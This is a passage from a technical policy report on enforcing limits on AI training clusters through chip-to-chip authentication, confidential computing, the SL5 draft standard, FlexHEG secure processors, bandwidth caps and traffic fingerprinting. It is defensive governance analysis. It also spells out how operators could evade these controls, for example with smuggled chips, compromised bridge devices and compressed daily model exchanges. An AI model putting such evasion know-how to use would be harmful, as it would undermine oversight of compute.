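3. X signs the nonce together with a report of its configuration, including its firmware version, its pod and the date its authorisation expires. The signed message also contains a temporary public key for this connection.
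4. A verifies the signature and compares the report with its policy. The firmware must be an approved version, the authorisation must be current, X must belong to A's pod, and A must have room for another peer under its cap.
5. X carries out the same checks on A.
6. The two chips calculate a shared session key and use it to encrypt everything they send each other.
7. If any check fails, A creates no session key. It sends X no data and discards whatever X sends.

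The sixth step works even if someone records every message. In a toy version, the chips publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. A secretly picks 6 and sends the remainder of 5⁶ divided by 23, which is 8. X secretly picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵ divided by 23, which is 19. A then calculates the remainder of 19⁶ divided by 23, X calculates the remainder of 8¹⁵ divided by 23, and both get 2. An eavesdropper has seen 8 and 19 but neither secret, and with realistically large numbers, working out the secrets would take impractically long. Because X signed its temporary public key, another device cannot substitute its own key.

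The kinds of ungoverned chip described in the first section would fail at different points:

| Chip that asks to connect | Check that it fails |
|---|---|
| Older chip without attestation | Certificate: it has none |
| Another maker's chip | Certificate: A does not accept the signature |
| Device posing as a governed chip | Challenge: it lacks the private key |
| Smuggled chip of the same model | Policy: the verifier has not assigned it to the pod |

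The smuggled chip is the hardest case because its key and certificate are genuine. If A accepted every chip from its own maker, it would accept this one too. The verifier must therefore issue pod authorisations separately from the maker's certificates and know who owns each chip. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) also concludes that on-chip controls need a system for tracking ownership.

Future chips may lack the circuits to encrypt their fastest links. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that such chips could instead challenge each other at random times, though they expect this to be less secure. A correct answer shows that a genuine chip responded at that moment, but not that the data sent afterwards came from that chip.

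Occasional challenges can also miss short transfers. Suppose A issues a challenge every ten minutes on average, and an unauthorised device that cannot answer connects for three seconds at a time. Each connection has about a 0.5% chance of coinciding with a challenge, so the chance of at least one coinciding over 500 connections is about 92%. Random challenges could reveal a long training run that breaks the rule, but only after much of the data had crossed.

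### From two chips to thousands

The verifier can give each chip a short signed statement, such as "chip 5127 belongs to pod 41 until 1 March", which the chip sends to its peers. Chips then don't need to store a list of every chip in their pod, and checking a peer takes the same work in a pod of 10,000 as in a pod of ten.

A chip needs to check only the chips it exchanges data with, so a run on 10,000 chips does not require checking all of the roughly 50 million possible pairs. If each chip had 100 peers and a check took 10 milliseconds, every chip could finish its checks in about a second, before training began. In one common form of all-reduce, the chips form a ring and each exchanges data only with its two neighbours. If one chip in the ring is unauthorised, both neighbours refuse to connect to it and the operation cannot start.

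O'Gara and colleagues describe the peer cap in one place as a limit on the total number of connected chips, and in another as a limit on how many chips each one can communicate with. The second version hardly restricts cluster size. Even if each chip could have only two peers, 10,000 chips could still form a ring and add up their gradients, and each would send at most twice as much data as the gradient list contains. To limit the cluster, chips must also reject peers from other pods. The size of a pod then depends on how many authorisations the verifier has issued for it.

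Repairs complicate these restrictions. At the rate in Google DeepMind's simulation, about one failure per chip per year, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 27 failures a day, although many need only a restart. O'Gara and colleagues expect replacements to be a particular problem for the fixed set, because the manufacturer decides its membership at assembly. They ask whether the membership can be updated securely.

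With signed statements, the verifier could authorise the new chip and withdraw the old one's authorisation. However, the old chip would still hold a statement that looks valid, so its peers would need an up-to-date list of withdrawn statements, or the statements would have to expire quickly. The verifier could also authorise spare chips in advance so that repairs don't have to wait for approval. If the spares amounted to 2% of the cluster, an operator who secretly used them all at once would gain at most 2% in speed.

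Authorisations that expire quickly make the operator dependent on the verifier's service for renewals. If authorisations last 30 days and chips renew them after 20, the service can be down for ten days before any chip loses its connections. When an authorisation expires, the chip could refuse new connections but keep existing ones for a few hours so the operator can save the model.

Expiry dates also require a clock that the owner cannot set back. O'Gara and colleagues describe a separate licensing design that avoids this requirement, because its licences expire after a set amount of computing. Losing a pod authorisation would be less drastic than losing a licence. A chip without a pod could still work at full speed alone, whereas Ansari says that an unlicensed chip in RAND's version of licensing falls to 1% of its normal performance.

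### Why the rule covers connections and not operations

A chip cannot easily apply a rule such as "refuse any all-reduce that includes an ungoverned chip", though a policymaker might prefer a rule that specifies exactly what it is meant to prevent. The all-reduce exists as a single operation only in the communication library, which turns it into instructions to copy data between memory addresses and add lists of numbers.

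In the earlier HetCCL example, group A got one of its totals by adding its own sum, 3, to the 7 it received from group B. Chips constantly do the same kind of addition within a model's layers, so nothing in the arithmetic shows that the 7 is a gradient or that it came from another maker's chip.

HetCCL's design would also satisfy the policymaker's rule while defeating its purpose, because every all-reduce on the governed side includes only governed chips. Data from the ungoverned chips arrives as an ordinary transfer into memory. A check inside the library would not help much either, because the operator chooses which library to run.

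Rules about connections don't require interpreting the data, but they must identify the right device. In a device-direct transfer between servers, a chip's immediate neighbour is a network card, and the other chip may be several devices away. A chip that checked only its neighbour could approve a legitimate card without identifying the chip that would receive the data. Chip-to-chip encryption solves this problem because the cards and switches in between cannot decrypt the data, and only the chip that passed the sending chip's checks has the key.

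### Where to enforce the rule

O'Gara and colleagues compare several places where a cluster could enforce its limits. Each sees a different part of the cluster.

| Place | What it can see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Management software | Often the whole cluster | The operator controls it, and it differs between suppliers |
| Network card | Devices connected to it | The operator could install a card without the rule |
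| Switch | Devices connected to it | The rule could disrupt other uses of the network |
| Chip's links and firmware | The chip's own connections | Full protection needs a new chip design |

Management software is the easiest option when the operator is cooperative, since NVIDIA's tools already report how a cluster is connected, but it offers little assurance against an operator who wants to break the rule. Network cards and switches sit outside the chip, so an operator could replace them without losing any computing power.

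The chip is therefore the best place to enforce a rule that must hold even if the owner doesn't cooperate. Signed authorisations and session keys would let it enforce the rule without observing the whole cluster. Circuits at its links would block unauthorised traffic, and its firmware would hold the policy so that the maker could correct mistakes without replacing the chip.

A firmware update might add identity checks to some chips already in use. CNAS proposes using firmware for early versions of a related control, an operating licence, on chips exported to places with a high risk of diversion. An owner might keep the old firmware, which is one reason for A to check X's firmware version before connecting. But firmware cannot add missing encryption circuits, so many existing chips could use only the weaker random challenges.

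The two-speed switch in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies on inspectors and needs no changes to the chips. Ansari rates external limits on cluster size as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no basic research. Such limits could cover existing chips while makers develop better ones.

### What pods would cost

The identity check needs very little circuitry. Ansari cites a design by Petrie whose signature-verification circuit has about 40,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion on an H100. Encrypting data at the full speed of the links takes more circuitry. The H100 has circuits that encrypt traffic over its PCIe connection, which carries about 64 GB/s in each direction. Its NVLink ports carry 450 GB/s, seven times as much, and O'Gara and colleagues expect that these ports would need their own encryption circuits.

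Chip makers have a commercial reason to add encrypted links. The links also protect a model's weights from thieves who tap the connections, and confidential computing across many chips, the subject of the next section, probably requires them. A governance scheme would then mainly need to add the rule for who receives keys.

Encryption also adds some delay, which matters most for tensor parallelism. In the first section's example, 400 all-reduces over Blackwell's NVLink took about 0.04 seconds. If eight chips performed each all-reduce as a ring, it would take 14 transfers in sequence. An extra microsecond per transfer would then add 5.6 milliseconds, or about 13% of the communication time, and an extra tenth of a microsecond would add about 1%. Neither delay would noticeably slow a pipeline or a once-per-step exchange of gradients.

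Some switches speed up an all-reduce by adding the chips' values themselves, which they cannot do if the values are encrypted and they lack the keys. The operator would have to give up this feature, or the verifier would have to authorise the switch as a member of the pod and let it hold keys. In the second case, the switch would also need protection from tampering.

The hardware would take the longest to put in place. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure on-chip controls, and Ansari cites a further four years until enough chips have them. If development began in late 2026, chip-enforced pods would become widespread between 2032 and 2034. Until then, operators could still use the chips they already own, which would not block connections to unauthorised peers. Ansari also warns that the plan depends on a few companies making nearly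 all advanced chips, which may not remain true for much longer than the controls take to develop.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing fixed sets alongside FlexHEG, a more ambitious design that puts a supervising processor in a sealed box with each chip. Fixed sets are simpler and could reduce risk sooner.

### Tampering

A chip's owner can open, probe and test it indefinitely. CNAS points out that makers generally don't design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Protecting a chip against its owner is hard. Ansari lists several successful attacks over the years on Intel's SGX, an older technology for protecting programs from a computer's owner.

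An operator would have to tamper with every chip to defeat some other controls, such as limits on each chip's computing. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that with pods, a few compromised devices might be enough to carry averaged gradients between groups that are supposed to be separate.

CNAS proposes that chipmakers begin with tamper-evident chips, on which any interference leaves permanent marks, and work towards tamper-proof ones. Ansari also considers tamper evidence the right standard and compares it with nuclear inspections, which aim to detect violations. Tamper evidence works only if someone inspects the chips, and the bridge problem makes inspection harder. If half of 10,000 chips showed signs of tampering, inspecting ten at random would almost certainly reveal at least one. If only eight did, inspecting 500 at random would have about a 34% chance of finding at least one. A verifier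 could improve those odds by concentrating on the pod's external connections and the chips closest to them.

### Lawful clusters with mixed chips

A governed chip that rejected connections from all unfamiliar chips would rule out lawful clusters that mix chips from different makers or generations. This could also benefit the chip's maker, since customers who already owned its chips would have to keep buying them.

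The rule does not have to depend on the maker. If several makers used compatible certificates, a verifier could authorise an AMD chip and an NVIDIA chip for the same pod, and each would accept the other's signature. Governed chips from different makers could then train together, as they do with HetCCL. This would require cooperation between competitors and further technical work, since O'Gara and colleagues list the secure identification of different kinds of devices as an open research question.

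Older chips without secure keys are harder to accommodate. The verifier could allow them a slow, metered connection to the pod, or the operator could use them for separate jobs. An operator with a large governed cluster and a few older chips, as in the worked estimate, would lose little, but a university or small company whose chips were mostly old could lose much more.

### Power over customers

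Whoever issues authorisations could withhold them to put pressure on a company or a country. A regulator able to lower a cap remotely could break up a customer's cluster. Ansari considers the political objection to remote control of chips more serious than the technical one, because many states would refuse to give another government such leverage.

Even the suspicion that chips contain such controls can harm sales. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over claims that H20 chips could report their location or be disabled remotely. NVIDIA denied that the chips had any back door. CSIS warns that enforcement features in US chips give foreign competitors an opportunity. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, had complained more broadly about export controls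 in *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), a response to the October 2023 export rule, writing that their complexity was already leading foreign customers to avoid US technology. The association has an interest in looser controls because its members make most of their sales abroad. But a customer who buys other chips for this reason adds to the stock of ungoverned chips.

Chipmakers could also misuse this power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip company could use governance features to enforce its own terms of service, for example to stop customers from building training clusters out of gaming cards. They present this as a reason for companies to adopt the features, though customers could reasonably refuse them because of it.

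One safeguard is to let the issuer decide which chips join a pod but give it no means of reading their data or switching them off. CNAS argues that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. Another safeguard is to divide the issuer's authority among several governments. Any one of them could then shut a cluster down if every renewal needs all their signatures, or protect a cluster that breaks the rules if all must agree before an authorisation ends early. Ansari finds that such arrangements exist only as concepts, without detailed designs.

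Governments could also offer export access in return. CNAS recommends that the US promise chipmakers access to export markets if they build in specified security features. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* similarly proposes replacing blanket bans with restrictions that depend on how easily someone could smuggle or misuse a product. Buyers who would otherwise get no advanced chips might accept a pod, but those who can already get unrestricted chips have little reason to unless the law requires it.

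## NVIDIA confidential computing and the SL5 standard: peer authentication in practice

A pod needs chips that can check one another's identity and encrypt the data they exchange. NVIDIA already sells part of this as confidential computing, which protects programs and data while a chip is working on them. Its Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the traffic between them, and its Rubin generation extends the protection to a rack of 72. But NVIDIA's documents describe no GPU that checks another GPU's identity and refuses to work with it, and the machine's operator can leave the protection off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, would require accelerators to authenticate each other but reports gaps in current products.

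### How a GPU joins a protected system

On an ordinary rented server, the cloud company's software can read the customer's memory. Confidential computing puts the customer's program in a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server whose memory the host processor shields from all other software. Intel and AMD make processors with this feature. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper from NVIDIA, explains how a GPU joins such a machine:

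1. The host's administrator turns on the confidential mode, and the GPU restarts in it.
2. The GPU loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The driver, the software in the virtual machine that controls the GPU, agrees on a session key with the GPU's firmware. They use the kind of key exchange described in the previous section.
4. The virtual machine requests the GPU's attestation and checks it.
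5. Programs can now run on the GPU.
6. When the virtual machine closes, the system clears the GPU and destroys the keys.

The driver and the GPU then encrypt everything they send each other. Both sides count the messages and use the count in the encryption. If someone records message 57 and sends it again, the GPU tries to decrypt it as message 58 and rejects it. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's memory directly, so the two sides copy encrypted data through a shared area called a bounce buffer. Blackwell GPUs can avoid this copying by encrypting the PCIe link, if the host processor supports it.

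In this procedure the virtual machine checks the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe no step in which one GPU checks another.

### What each generation encrypts

| Configuration | Traffic between host and GPU | Traffic between GPUs over NVLink | What attests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one GPU | Encrypted | None | GPU and host processor |
| Hopper, eight GPUs | Encrypted | Unencrypted | GPUs, switches and host processor |
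| Blackwell, one GPU | Encrypted | None | GPU and host processor |
| Blackwell, up to eight GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | GPUs and host processor |
| Rubin, rack of 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | GPUs and host processors |

The eight-GPU mode for Hopper also includes the server's four NVLink switches. NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption in this mode to improve performance. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. O'Gara and colleagues expected a pod to need these circuits. Software support came later than the chips. One user in the thread found that NVLink disappeared when eight GPUs ran in confidential mode, and was told to wait for a future release. A later post confirms that eight B200s work with driver version 590.

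NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Rubin rack as a single security domain that covers 72 GPUs, 36 host processors and the links between them. VentureBeat calls Rubin the first platform to offer this protection across a whole rack. Rubin was entering volume production in mid-2026, and systems were due to reach customers in the autumn, according to Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026).

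Encrypted NVLink traffic does not prove that the GPUs have authenticated each other. Two GPUs need a shared key, but the driver could supply it to both. Each GPU would then encrypt data for whichever device the driver had chosen, so the host would still decide which devices to trust. NVIDIA's white paper does not explain how Blackwell GPUs get their NVLink keys.

NVIDIA already provides some of what a peer check needs. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that NVIDIA burns a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU at manufacture. In its GB200 racks, the switch-system components that perform attestation also have their own keys, and NVIDIA provides certificates that chain back to its own certificate authority. A GPU that stored NVIDIA's public key could therefore check a neighbour's certificate without querying the host. It would still need firmware to make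 the check and act on the result.

The protected groups are also small compared with a training cluster. A cluster of 10,000 Blackwell chips in groups of eight would have 1,250 separate virtual machines. Only the GPU and its driver hold the session key for traffic between the GPU and its host, so the virtual machine decrypts any data that takes this route before it goes to another server. The operator's own software can then send the data anywhere.

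This detour would probably not slow a pipeline much. Assuming encrypted copies between GPU and host ran at only 4 GB/s, each copy in the HETHUB example would take 17 milliseconds, compared with about 350 milliseconds of computing per microbatch. Confidential mode would therefore do little to discourage an operator from adding ungoverned chips.

According to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, all the GPUs in a server must be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine. This requirement covers only GPUs in the same server and does not restrict which other servers they exchange data with.

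### What network cards check

Data leaving the server or rack travels through network cards, which by default identify a connection and not the chip behind it. An ordinary Ethernet card delivers traffic using addresses, which are numbers in each message that don't prove identity. The US standards body NIST, whose text Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, lists addresses as one way to identify devices. Another is IEEE 802.1X, which requires a device to authenticate before it can use the network.

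RDMA cards add a check on memory access. The host registers an area of memory and gives the other side a number for it, and the card accepts a remote read or write only if the request includes the right number. Anyone who has that number can access the memory.

Owners can add encryption with MACsec, IPsec or TLS. MACsec protects Ethernet traffic between two neighbouring devices, such as a network card and a switch. IPsec protects traffic between two endpoints on a network, and TLS protects it between two programs. All three can authenticate the other end. But the owner decides which keys to accept, and the other end is a card, a host or a program, so these protocols don't authenticate one accelerator to another. Attestation by the network card doesn't do this either.

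The SL5 draft requires links between sites to have two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. These devices would keep out eavesdroppers just as well if one site held declared chips and the other undeclared ones.

### What encryption costs

NVIDIA reports that confidential computing reaches at best 98% of normal performance during inference, the use of a finished model. It tested the Qwen 3.5 model on Blackwell GPUs with SGLang, a program for serving language models, and varied the number of simultaneous requests and the input and output lengths. In its Blackwell overview, NVIDIA claims nearly identical throughput and lists training among the uses, but gives no measurement for training.

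The slowdown occurs because the GPU needs extra time to accept each piece of work securely and because encryption lowers the bandwidth between host and GPU. If each piece of work takes an extra 5 microseconds to start, a calculation that normally takes 20 microseconds takes 25% longer, while one that normally takes 2 milliseconds takes only 0.25% longer. Training a large model involves many long calculations, so this delay should often be relatively small. Attestation also adds little time, since it normally happens once at startup.

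Training on many GPUs depends more on the links between them. The claim that Blackwell encrypts NVLink at close to full speed is about bandwidth. It doesn't cover how much latency encryption adds, and tensor parallelism is sensitive to latency, as the previous section's example showed. A useful test would be to train the same model on the same eight GPUs with encryption on and off, then repeat the comparison across several servers, where the traffic also passes through the hosts.

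If a mandatory encrypted mode slowed training by 2%, the 16,384-chip cluster in the worked estimate would lose the equivalent of about 328 chips. That loss would be small compared with the gain from a large undeclared group of chips.

### AMD and Huawei

AMD appears in NVIDIA's documents as a maker of host processors. Its SEV-SNP technology, which protects a virtual machine's memory, is one of the two host technologies on which the Hopper and Blackwell modes depend. A verifier cannot infer from SEV-SNP that two AMD accelerators encrypt their traffic or check each other. The verifier would need separate evidence about the accelerators and their links.

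In 2024, researchers published Ascend-CC, a design for Huawei's Ascend chips. As Thiergart and colleagues describe it, the design does not rely on the host processor for security. The accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host can reach, whereas Blackwell depends on the host processor's protections for this. Ascend-CC shows what a chip could do, but it is a research design and not a Huawei product.

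Its firmware also checks that operations run in an approved order. This addresses what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, in which individually harmless operations leak data when combined. For example, a chip might allow one operation that moves data within its memory and another that sends a public results area to the host. If the first moved a model's weights into that area, the second would leak them. Such a check could also help a governed chip detect a forbidden all-reduce, which can't be identified from the arithmetic of its additions alone. But training runs many operations in changing combinations, and Thiergart and colleagues list whether such checks are feasible for training as an open question.

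### The SL5 draft

SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level in a 2024 RAND report on protecting AI models from theft. It is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, who can devote the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion to a single operation. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from AI companies contributed to its work, but the group notes that this does not imply endorsement. The SL5 standard is voluntary and still at version 0.1, dated March 2026.

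The draft adapts an existing catalogue of NIST security controls. Four of its requirements bear directly on pods:

- Accelerators must "authenticate each other before exchanging data, without host-mediated trust".
- They must encrypt everything they send over chip-to-chip links such as NVLink.
- Each accelerator must control the host's access to its memory, and the host must be unable to override this even with full administrative rights.
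- Accelerators must accept only firmware signed by their maker.

Together these cover most of what a governed chip would need to refuse a connection. They mainly lack a rule, set by an outsider, about which authenticated chips are acceptable peers.

The draft names no product that meets these requirements. It notes that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the host processor, and that commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Rubin's encryption covers more links, but NVIDIA describes one domain that includes the host processors, which does not establish that a Rubin GPU can protect itself from its host. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. They advise companies to approach chipmakers while new chips are still being designed, because security hardware takes years to develop.

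The draft also requires something close to a pod: all systems that can read a protected model's weights must be in a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside one building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so that even an undetected thief would need too long to copy the weights. The draft sets no number for this limit. Enclaves cannot connect directly to each other, and larger transfers between them must be made on encrypted storage devices.

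Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make training across several sites infeasible, but they speculate that, for example, reinforcement learning might work with gradients exchanged once a day on physical media. On HETHUB's cluster, a day is about 2,000 training steps. In the 2023 DiLoCo tests, exchanging data every 1,000 steps carried only a modest penalty, so daily exchange might be feasible for ordinary training too. A verifier who relied on slow connections between pods would need rules for storage devices as well as cables.

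### Whom the protection serves

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) distinguishes between the roles of model owner, data owner and compute provider. For example, a hospital might use another company's model on rented GPUs. The hospital wants to keep patient records from the cloud provider, and the model's owner wants to keep the weights from both the hospital and the provider. Attestation lets each owner withhold its secrets until it has verified that the machine is in a protected state.

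In a large training run, one developer may fill all three roles. It has the model and the data and controls any undeclared chips it wants to add, so no party needs protection from another. For AI companies that operate dedicated machines, NVIDIA offers a mode that excludes the infrastructure owner but still trusts the company's own host software and administrators, the people a governance rule would have to bind.

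The developer can also leave the mode off. A verifier expecting an attestation might notice that it was missing, but the GPU would keep training at normal speed.

Confidential mode can make a verifier's work harder. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that it disables the GPU's performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing, and limits the server's management processor to basic information about the card's health. Encryption also hides the contents of the traffic between the GPU and the host. A verifier who planned to estimate the amount of training from these signals would lose much of the evidence unless the chip reported it in some other protected way.

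### What would have to change

The protected mode would have to be mandatory. Existing GPUs run only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and their hardware prevents changes to it until the next restart. In principle, NVIDIA could release firmware that always encrypts and always checks peers, provided that the chip could not be returned to an older version. Engineers would still need to measure their programs' performance. NVIDIA's current development mode allows this by keeping encryption on while making the performance counters available, but there would have to be a rule on who may use it.

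Someone other than the owner would have to hold the keys that grant permission. One of NVIDIA's designs offers a commercial precedent. The model provider keeps the key to an encrypted model and releases it only after attestation, either directly or through a separate key broker service. NVIDIA says this protects the model from the company running the machine. A verifier could issue pod authorisations in a similar way. But a model provider that withholds its key blocks only its own model, and the operator can still train another one. A missing pod authorisation has to stop the chip's outside connections whatever program it is running, so the chip itself must enforce the refusal.

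Owners also control the chip's power and network. NVIDIA does not claim that its modes protect against denial of service, which includes cutting off the network. This is reasonable for a product meant to keep data secret, but a governed chip would need the expiring authorisations described in the previous section. Otherwise, its owner could keep an old permission by disconnecting the chip from the verifier.

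Making the chips resist physical attack is the hardest of these changes. NVIDIA aims to stop simple attacks, such as a device placed on a PCIe connection to read the traffic, but not sophisticated ones. Researchers have published physical attacks on commercial confidential-computing systems. The SL5 draft goes further than NVIDIA. It calls for tamper protection for the compute cores and memory as well as the security module, and possibly automatic erasure of sensitive data when the chip detects an attack. Reuel and colleagues list both anti-tamper hardware and enforcing limits on computing among the open problems of technical AI governance.

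Even a chip that met the SL5 requirements would rely partly on the security of the building around it. The draft standard calls for shielded rooms, intrusion alarms and at least two authorised people present at all times, and a company's own security chief may certify that the site complies. This makes sense when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service. If the aim is to constrain the company itself, the verifier would need its own inspectors or seals, or a chip that could resist years of tampering by a well-equipped owner.

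## FlexHEG and traffic monitoring: controlling what leaves through the host

A governed chip can reject every ungoverned peer and still take part in a mixed training run, because it has to return its results to its host, and the host can send them anywhere. Researchers have proposed three ways to address this. A verifier could cap how much data leaves a pod, put a sealed processor around each chip to check everything that goes in or out, or record the cluster's traffic and check it later.

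A bandwidth cap can stop any form of pooling that exchanges data at every training step. It is much weaker against groups that exchange a compressed model once a day, because that can use as little bandwidth as ordinary text output. To stop those groups, someone has to check what the data contains, and nobody has yet shown that this works on a large cluster.

### Why refusing peers is not enough

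In HetCCL, each maker's chips form a group that adds up its own gradients, and only the totals pass between groups. If the governed chips formed one group, each would exchange data only with authorised peers, so every identity check would succeed. The totals would leave the group as ordinary output.

Encryption between chips doesn't prevent this, because a chip must eventually output data its host can read. The SL5 draft would stop the host from reading the chip's memory at will, but the operator's program would still determine what the chip outputs.

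Pods are still useful because they force the traffic onto a slower route with fewer exits, where a verifier can limit or watch it. The tests of H2 and HetCCL showed that the slower route is a weak deterrent by itself.

### Testing a cap with numbers

The table compares what might leave a pod while it trains or runs Llama 2 70B. The last column uses the speed of HETHUB's cluster, 93,500 tokens per second, and batches of four million tokens.

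| What leaves the pod | Bytes per token processed | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 | 3 Mb/s |
| Text streamed one token at a time | about 200 | 150 Mb/s |
| Activations at a pipeline boundary | 16,384 | 12 Gb/s |
| Gradients at every step | 35,000 | 26 Gb/s |
| DiLoCo update every 500 steps, 16-bit | 70 | 52 Mb/s |
| Whole model once a day, 16-bit | 17 | 13 Mb/s |
| Whole model once a day, 4-bit | 4 | 3 Mb/s |

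A pipeline boundary carries about 4,000 times as much data as text, so a bandwidth cap can easily separate the two. With a cap of 100 Mb/s, the pod could send 30 times as much text as it needs to, while a pipeline would run at less than 1% of its normal speed. The operator might have to change how it sends text, though. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that chat services often send each token in its own message, with about 200 bytes of labels. Sending ten tokens per message would remove most of that overhead.

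Sending the whole model once a day is much harder to block:

70 billion weights × 2 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 13 Mb/s

At four bits per weight, the rate falls to that of the text. One exchange a day might still be enough for training on this cluster, as the previous section noted, because a day is only about 2,000 steps.

A fixed cap has more effect on a faster cluster. The 16,384 governed chips in the worked estimate would process 15.6 million tokens per second when training this model. Under a 100 Mb/s cap, one 4-bit exchange would take 47 minutes, long enough for nearly 11,000 steps with batches of four million tokens, or about 2,600 steps with batches of 17 million. These step counts don't depend on model size, because doubling the number of weights doubles both the time to send them and the time to process each token. A lower cap would spread the exchanges further apart, beyond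 anything the DiLoCo tests covered.

The same chips would need about 500 Mb/s to send text at that speed, so a strict cap suits a pod that only trains. A pod serving many users needs a looser cap, which would also let rare exchanges through.

Backups are another problem for a cap. Operators regularly save the weights and optimizer state so they can restart after a failure. One such checkpoint of this model takes at least 420 GB, three times as much as a daily 16-bit exchange. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, suggest exempting data encrypted so that only the same cluster can decrypt it. The operator could then store backups anywhere, and other chips could not use them.

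They also suggest averaging the limit over several days, so that data can move quickly at the start and end of a job. This makes lawful work easier but doesn't reduce the total amount of data that can leave. At an average of 13 Mb/s, a pod could send out 980 GB in a week, which is enough for one checkpoint and four copies of the model.

In reinforcement learning, the effect of a bandwidth cap depends on which chips generate the answers. If the ungoverned chips do, the governed chips must send them new weights. At INTELLECT-2's pace, that takes nearly 400 Mb/s, so a 100 Mb/s cap would slow training considerably. If the governed chips generate the answers, only about 1 Mb/s of text leaves the pod, and no practical cap would stop it.

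A cap on outgoing data can stop tensor parallelism, pipeline parallelism, and data parallelism that exchanges data at every step. It can also stop methods that exchange data only rarely, if the pod has little other reason to send data out. If the pod serves users or often exports models, a verifier would have to check the content of what it sends. Even then, the verifier may not detect that another model is learning from the pod's answers, because those answers look like the ones customers receive.

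### FlexHEG: a guard around every chip

FlexHEG stands for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Petrie and Aarne have developed the idea since the 2024 report, most recently in the technical volume of a three-part series, *Part II*. The design has four main parts:

- **A secure processor** runs the rules and signs statements about what the accelerator has done. Its design would be open for anyone to inspect.
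- **An interlock** routes all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator through a point that the secure processor can read and block. This includes traffic to the host.
- **A sealed enclosure** surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the secure processor. If its sensors detect tampering, it erases the secret keys and permanently disables the accelerator, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.
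- **An update process** accepts new rules only if enough authorised parties have signed them, such as three of five governments.

The simplest rule for the host path is a bandwidth cap. Petrie and colleagues' scheme works much like a pod, but limits the chips' combined computing speed instead of their number.

Under a second rule, once training passes a set amount of computing, the secure processor would release the model's weights only if they are encrypted so that only other governed chips can decrypt them. The host could still forward the file to an ungoverned group, but that group couldn't use it.

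A third rule would count the computing behind each result. Each secure processor would attach a signed "receipt" to the gradients or weights it sends, and the processor receiving them would add up the receipts. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations, and two sets of results arrive with receipts for 6 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. The receiving processor would not combine them, because the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. Ungoverned chips cannot sign valid receipts, so a stricter version could reject all gradients that arrive without one.

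All of this depends on recognising gradients and weights. Training data and users' questions arrive without receipts, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could disguise the results of outside computation as training data. They suggest that developers keep verifiable records of their data for inspection. Answers must leave in readable form, so the secure processor has to distinguish them from pieces of a model.

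*Part II* considers four ways to establish what a program is doing. The developer could give auditors detailed logs. Software could try to classify unmodified programs. The developer could declare each computation in advance, and the secure processor could check that the accelerator follows the declaration. Or the accelerator could accept only programs written with an approved set of commands. For example, one command might return text to a user, and another might export weights, always encrypting them. Restricting the commands would make it much easier to check what a program is doing but would limit how researchers can work.

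The secure processor would also need a way to detect when an accelerator misreports its work, such as repeating a small sample of the calculations. A Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so a processor that could keep up with one unit would need about 1/192 of the chip's power.

Encryption adds to the cost. *Part II* estimates that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take computing equal to about 3% of an H100's capacity, and encrypting the traffic between chip and host about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits could do this work instead. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1% to 2% would be acceptable in typical cases, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% with strong political backing.

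The least certain assumption behind Petrie and colleagues' rules is that the parts of any single AI system need fast links to one another. They expect developers to find exceptions, and warn that the rules could push the industry towards systems made of loosely connected parts. DiLoCo is already one such exception, for training. Petrie and colleagues also recommend setting a conservative size limit for unsupervised groups, because better algorithms will probably reduce the computing needed to reach a dangerous level of capability.

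### Fingerprinting traffic at the exit

A verifier could instead leave the chips alone and monitor the data centre's connections to the outside world. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for this, which they call a Secure Gateway Device. It records a hash of everything that passes through it. A hash is a short number calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The procedure has five steps:

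1. The device overwrites the parts of each message's header that the sender could choose freely, and releases messages on a fixed schedule. This removes places where the operator could hide information.
2. It calculates a hash for each group of messages and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The operator stores the messages themselves.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. For each one, the operator sends the matching questions and answers to a secure facility.
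5. The facility runs the model on those questions again, rebuilds the messages and checks that they produce the same hash.

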